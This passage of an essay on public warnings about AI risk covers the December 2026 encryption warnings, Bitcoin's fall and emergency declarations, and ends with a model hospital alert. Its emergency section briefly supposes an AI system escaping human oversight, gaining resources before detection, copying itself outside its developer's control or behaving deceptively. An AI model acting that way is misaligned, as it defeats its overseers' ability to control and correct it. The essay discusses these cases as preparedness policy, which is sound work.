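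One of Mileti and Peek's example warnings says that conditions at a reactor will not be serious before 10 pm, and that people should be past the county line by 9:45. A long-run warning about AI usually can't say even roughly when conditions will become serious, but it can still give a deadline for the precaution, and it should, since people tend to wait without one. The sender can set the deadline by working out how long the precaution takes and how early people would want it in place. But the sender should say that the date is a target for finishing the work, or people may treat it as a failed prediction when nothing happens.

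Emergency alerts have a different timing problem, because the attack may change within minutes. The sender can at least promise the next message at a fixed hour. People are willing to keep checking for news. After Mount St. Helens became active, most residents of the area checked the radio at least four times a day for weeks.

Guidance is the weakest part of AI warnings to the public. Households can prepare for a cyberattack by installing updates, keeping some cash and writing down important phone numbers. In a biological attack, they would need ordinary public-health advice, whether or not AI had helped the attacker. If the danger is that a future system will escape human control, most of what an individual can do is political, such as voting or writing to a legislator. One person's letter has very little effect, even if a million letters might have a lot. Better wording can't make up for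 the lack of a protective action, and exaggerating what one letter can do will not convince many people.

Organisations have more options. A hospital can keep backups off its network and practise working on paper. An agency can decide in advance who may order a shutdown. The warning needs precise wording, because "disconnect" is as ambiguous as "evacuate". Someone told to disconnect might only log out or unplug a screen, which would not stop an attack.

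People may also distrust the source of an AI warning because AI companies have money at stake. In Mileti and Peek's sample wording, the mayor and the head of civil defence have just conferred with university scientists, the nuclear regulator and the local Red Cross. Whoever issues an AI warning could similarly name a company, a government agency and an outside evaluator, and say which of them examined the evidence directly. This would help people who want to know whether anyone checked the evidence, but it would do much less for people who trust none of the three.

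### The encryption warning of December 2026

The encryption warning is a good test of the list because it came from several sources within a few days. US agencies issued it on 2 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 3 December, and Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December. They all recommended post-quantum encryption, a newer type designed to withstand quantum computers.

| Content | The two companies | US and British officials |
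| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | Weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption, which have always existed | A "new" and "valid" discovery; adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later |
| Location | Some of the encryption that protects the internet, but not the post-quantum standards | Some algorithms in current use |
| Time | No immediate threat to the public; their own switch due by mid-2027 | "Immediately accelerate" for sensitive US networks; end of 2030 for Britain's highest-priority systems |
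| Guidance | Follow the National Security Agency's steps | Detailed steps for operators; in Britain, automatic updates for the public |
| Source | Two companies that consulted the US government | Three US agencies and the NCSC |

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and said they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose. Withholding these details did less harm than it would have in a flood warning, because the remedy was the same whichever algorithm was weak. The post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics, so an operator could start replacing old encryption without knowing exactly what was wrong with it.

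But the operator couldn't tell what to replace first. The National Security Agency (NSA) partly filled this gap with guidance that, Matishak and Martin reported, told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used for websites, software signatures and cryptocurrencies. The agency had never approved any of these methods for national security systems, and it did not say that anyone had broken them. A reader could take the list as a strong hint that someone had, or as routine housekeeping. The NSA also suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem covered "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". Someone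 who read both might reasonably wonder whether the stopgap was safe.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards that operators were being urged to adopt. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". That directly weakens response efficacy for an operator about to spend a large budget on those standards. The joint statement tried to restore confidence by explaining that the new weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice research and did not affect the standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, drew a different lesson, that organisations should become able to change algorithms quickly rather than rely on one. This is probably the better advice, since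 it would still help if the replacement failed too.

The two US messages, "no immediate threat" and "immediately accelerate", sound contradictory, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. They could both be right. Suppose attackers will be able to read today's encryption in ten years, and a hospital needs three years to replace it. Even if the hospital starts today, it will send its last vulnerable message in year three, and attackers who stored that message can read it seven years later. Anything that has to stay secret for more than seven years is therefore at risk. If the hospital waits two years before starting, the limit drops to five years. A card payment that matters for a week is safe in either case, but a medical record may not be.

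None of the US statements put it so simply, though a sentence or two would have been enough. Doing so wouldn't have revealed anything useful to an attacker, because the NSA had already said that adversaries were collecting encrypted data.

The deadlines were also hard to compare. An executive order from June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish the switch, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Britain kept its existing timetable. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew what the weaknesses were, brought their switch forward by several years to the first half of 2027. An operator looking for a social cue should probably give the companies' decision some weight, because moving early costs them money. But AI companies are unusually attractive targets and may need to hurry more than a school does.

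Britain gave households the clearest message. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) describes a briefing by Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said that people generally "should not worry about their bank account security". Those who use reputable services and devices with automatic updates would get the new encryption without doing anything. This is close to Mileti and Peek's advice to tell people outside a danger zone that they are safe and why. But Whitehouse could not give a full explanation. He declined to identify the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

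### Early reactions

Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, responded quickly, urging organisations late on 2 December to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible". Tangermann (2026) complained in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* that technology leaders were vague and sometimes contradicted each other. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement three days later as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse was imminent.

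If it was a reaction to the warning, Bitcoin's fall was the most dramatic one. The price dropped about 13% on 3 December and went as low as $50,926, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, thought that fears about cryptographic security explained a significant part of that day's selling. By early on 5 December the price was below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

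The companies' statement can't have caused this fall, because it seems to have come out afterwards. Bitcoin then rose from about $43,300 to almost $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The NSA's warning is a more plausible cause, but it can't explain the whole decline. The figures imply a price of about $82,000 in early November and near $59,000 just before the drop on 3 December, so more than half of the month's fall came before that day. The warning may have sped up a decline that had already begun.

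If fear of the warning did drive some of the selling, response efficacy may help explain why. Bitcoin owners can't install new encryption themselves, as website owners can, because the network changes only when enough of its participants agree. Standard Chartered halved its 2027 bitcoin price forecast to $100,000, warning that this decentralised governance could slow the encryption upgrade. Selling was one of the few things owners could do immediately, and it protected them from further losses but didn't fix the encryption.

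### Who would declare an AI emergency?

The US government had time to consult the companies before it spoke in December, but its two messages still confused people. In an emergency, it might have only an hour to consult them before it has to warn the public.

Nuclear power has a fairly clear procedure for issuing warnings. Mileti and Peek describe how plant staff detect a problem and judge whether it threatens the public. They then notify local or state officials, who decide whether to issue a warning and what it should tell people to do. Plants have dedicated lines because ordinary telephones may fail or be busy. Mileti and Peek also recommend joint exercises, and even recreational sports teams, because people who know each other work better together in a crisis. After Three Mile Island, American regulators introduced four classes of emergency for nuclear plants, with conditions that trigger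 each one.

An AI developer is in much the same position as the plant's staff, but the next steps are less settled. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied situations where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also found that governments and companies lacked a common framework for analysing the risk and did not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs.

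Detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Outside evaluators have since gained more access, and OpenAI has built a system that can halt a job's output within seconds. Neither change settles who outside the company should hear about a problem, or how soon. A halt system also can't stop a copy of a model running on someone else's computers. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it, so a threshold that requires certainty could be useless.

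They recommend a shared definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it, escalation procedures that developers rehearse regularly, and channels through which employees can report concerns. They also suggest that governments consider requiring incident reports. These steps are sensible but mostly for governments, developers and researchers. They don't cover what a hospital administrator, for example, should do during such an incident.

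A good threshold would be an event that two people looking at the same records would agree had happened, such as a model copying itself to a computer outside the company's control. Deceptive behavior would not be a good threshold because they could disagree about whether it had occurred, although it might be an excellent reason for the developer to investigate.

China's national emergency plan of 2025 lists AI security incidents among the emergencies that officials should prepare for. This is useful because the country already grades emergencies by severity and assigns responsibility for handling them, so officials don't have to invent a system during a crisis. But listing AI incidents doesn't establish when a model's misbehavior becomes an emergency, or what a hospital, for example, should then do.

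The United States has done more about the slow part of the problem. The June 2026 order sets deadlines for replacing encryption. In their joint statement of 2 December, the NSA and two other government offices described bringing together AI developers, cloud providers, chipmakers and operators of critical infrastructure to strengthen their defences. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also called for updating the government's cyber incident playbooks to account for AI. Playbooks help responders, but someone must also have the authority to send a public alert.

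Secrecy could make an emergency harder to handle. The NCSC learned of the encryption discovery from its American partner through classified channels. That worked well enough for a threat with a 2030 deadline, but a hospital facing an emergency can't act on a classified message. Governments could prepare by agreeing to make the instructions public even when the evidence stays secret.

They could also allow the declaration before anyone has proved that AI is involved, since proof may take days. If several hospitals lose their records within an hour and the problem is spreading, officials know enough to tell other hospitals to disconnect. They need much better evidence about the cause before deciding to stop the model behind the attack, if there is one. The developer can start looking for that evidence while the hospitals disconnect.

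### A model alert

The alert below is for hospitals during an imaginary attack. WardList is an invented program for scheduling staff, and the time is 2:10 pm. The second column gives the reason for each sentence.

| Sentence | Finding behind it |
| --- | --- |
| If your hospital uses WardList, disconnect its server from the network by 2:30 pm. | People under stress may read only the first few words, so the action and the deadline come first. |
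| Unplug the network cable and switch off wireless, but leave the power on. | People interpret a bare instruction such as "evacuate" in different ways. |
| The attack spreads between connected computers through WardList and locks patient records. | People can see the point of the advice when they understand how the hazard reaches them. |
| Disconnecting stopped it at two hospitals this morning. | Belief that the action works was one of the two best predictors of intending to evacuate. |
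| Act even if your screens look normal. | Most people in Joplin waited until they could see or hear the tornado. |
| We do not know whether an AI system is running the attack, but this advice applies either way. | Officials can admit doubt about a hazard while being definite about what to do. |
| Hospitals without WardList should stay connected, because we have found no other route of attack. | Many people around Three Mile Island left although officials had not advised them to. |
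| This alert comes from the state health department and the federal cybersecurity agency, whose staff examined both hospitals' networks. | A mix of sources is more believable, and a separate check is worth more than a repeated claim. |
| To confirm it, call the number on your emergency card, and do not rely on a chatbot. | People check warnings anyway, and a chatbot wrongly told users that a tsunami warning was over. |
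| We will send another message at 3 pm, even if nothing has changed. | Repeated messages reduce rumours and misunderstandings. |

Nobody has tested this alert. Each finding supports one sentence of it, and most of the evidence comes from hazards very different from a cyberattack. The full alert is also long enough that some people won't finish reading it. Experiments could compare it with a version containing only the first two sentences.

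The sentence about the two hospitals is probably the most valuable, but officials should leave it out if it isn't true. Early in an attack, they may have no such example and could instead explain why they expect disconnecting to work, which is weaker but honest. The sentence about hospitals without WardList is the riskiest, because an attacker that can change its methods may find another route by 2:40. If that happens, officials should send the 3 pm message early, repeat their previous advice and explain what has changed.

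The alert also relies on preparation. Someone must already have printed the emergency cards, the hospital has to know whether it uses WardList and where the server is, and the staff need paper schedules for the night shift.

Residents need a different message, because they have much less to do. American phone alerts can hold up to 360 characters, and this one uses about 265:

> State health dept: A cyberattack is disrupting some hospitals' records. The attack does not affect home phones or computers. In an emergency, call 911 as usual. If you have an appointment today, phone first. You do not need to do anything else. The next update will be at 3 pm.

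The warning to residents doesn't mention AI, because nothing they should do depends on it and the word might prompt some people to withdraw cash. But people who hear about the AI later may feel that officials were hiding something. The department could reduce that risk by publishing the hospitals' alert on its website at the same time.
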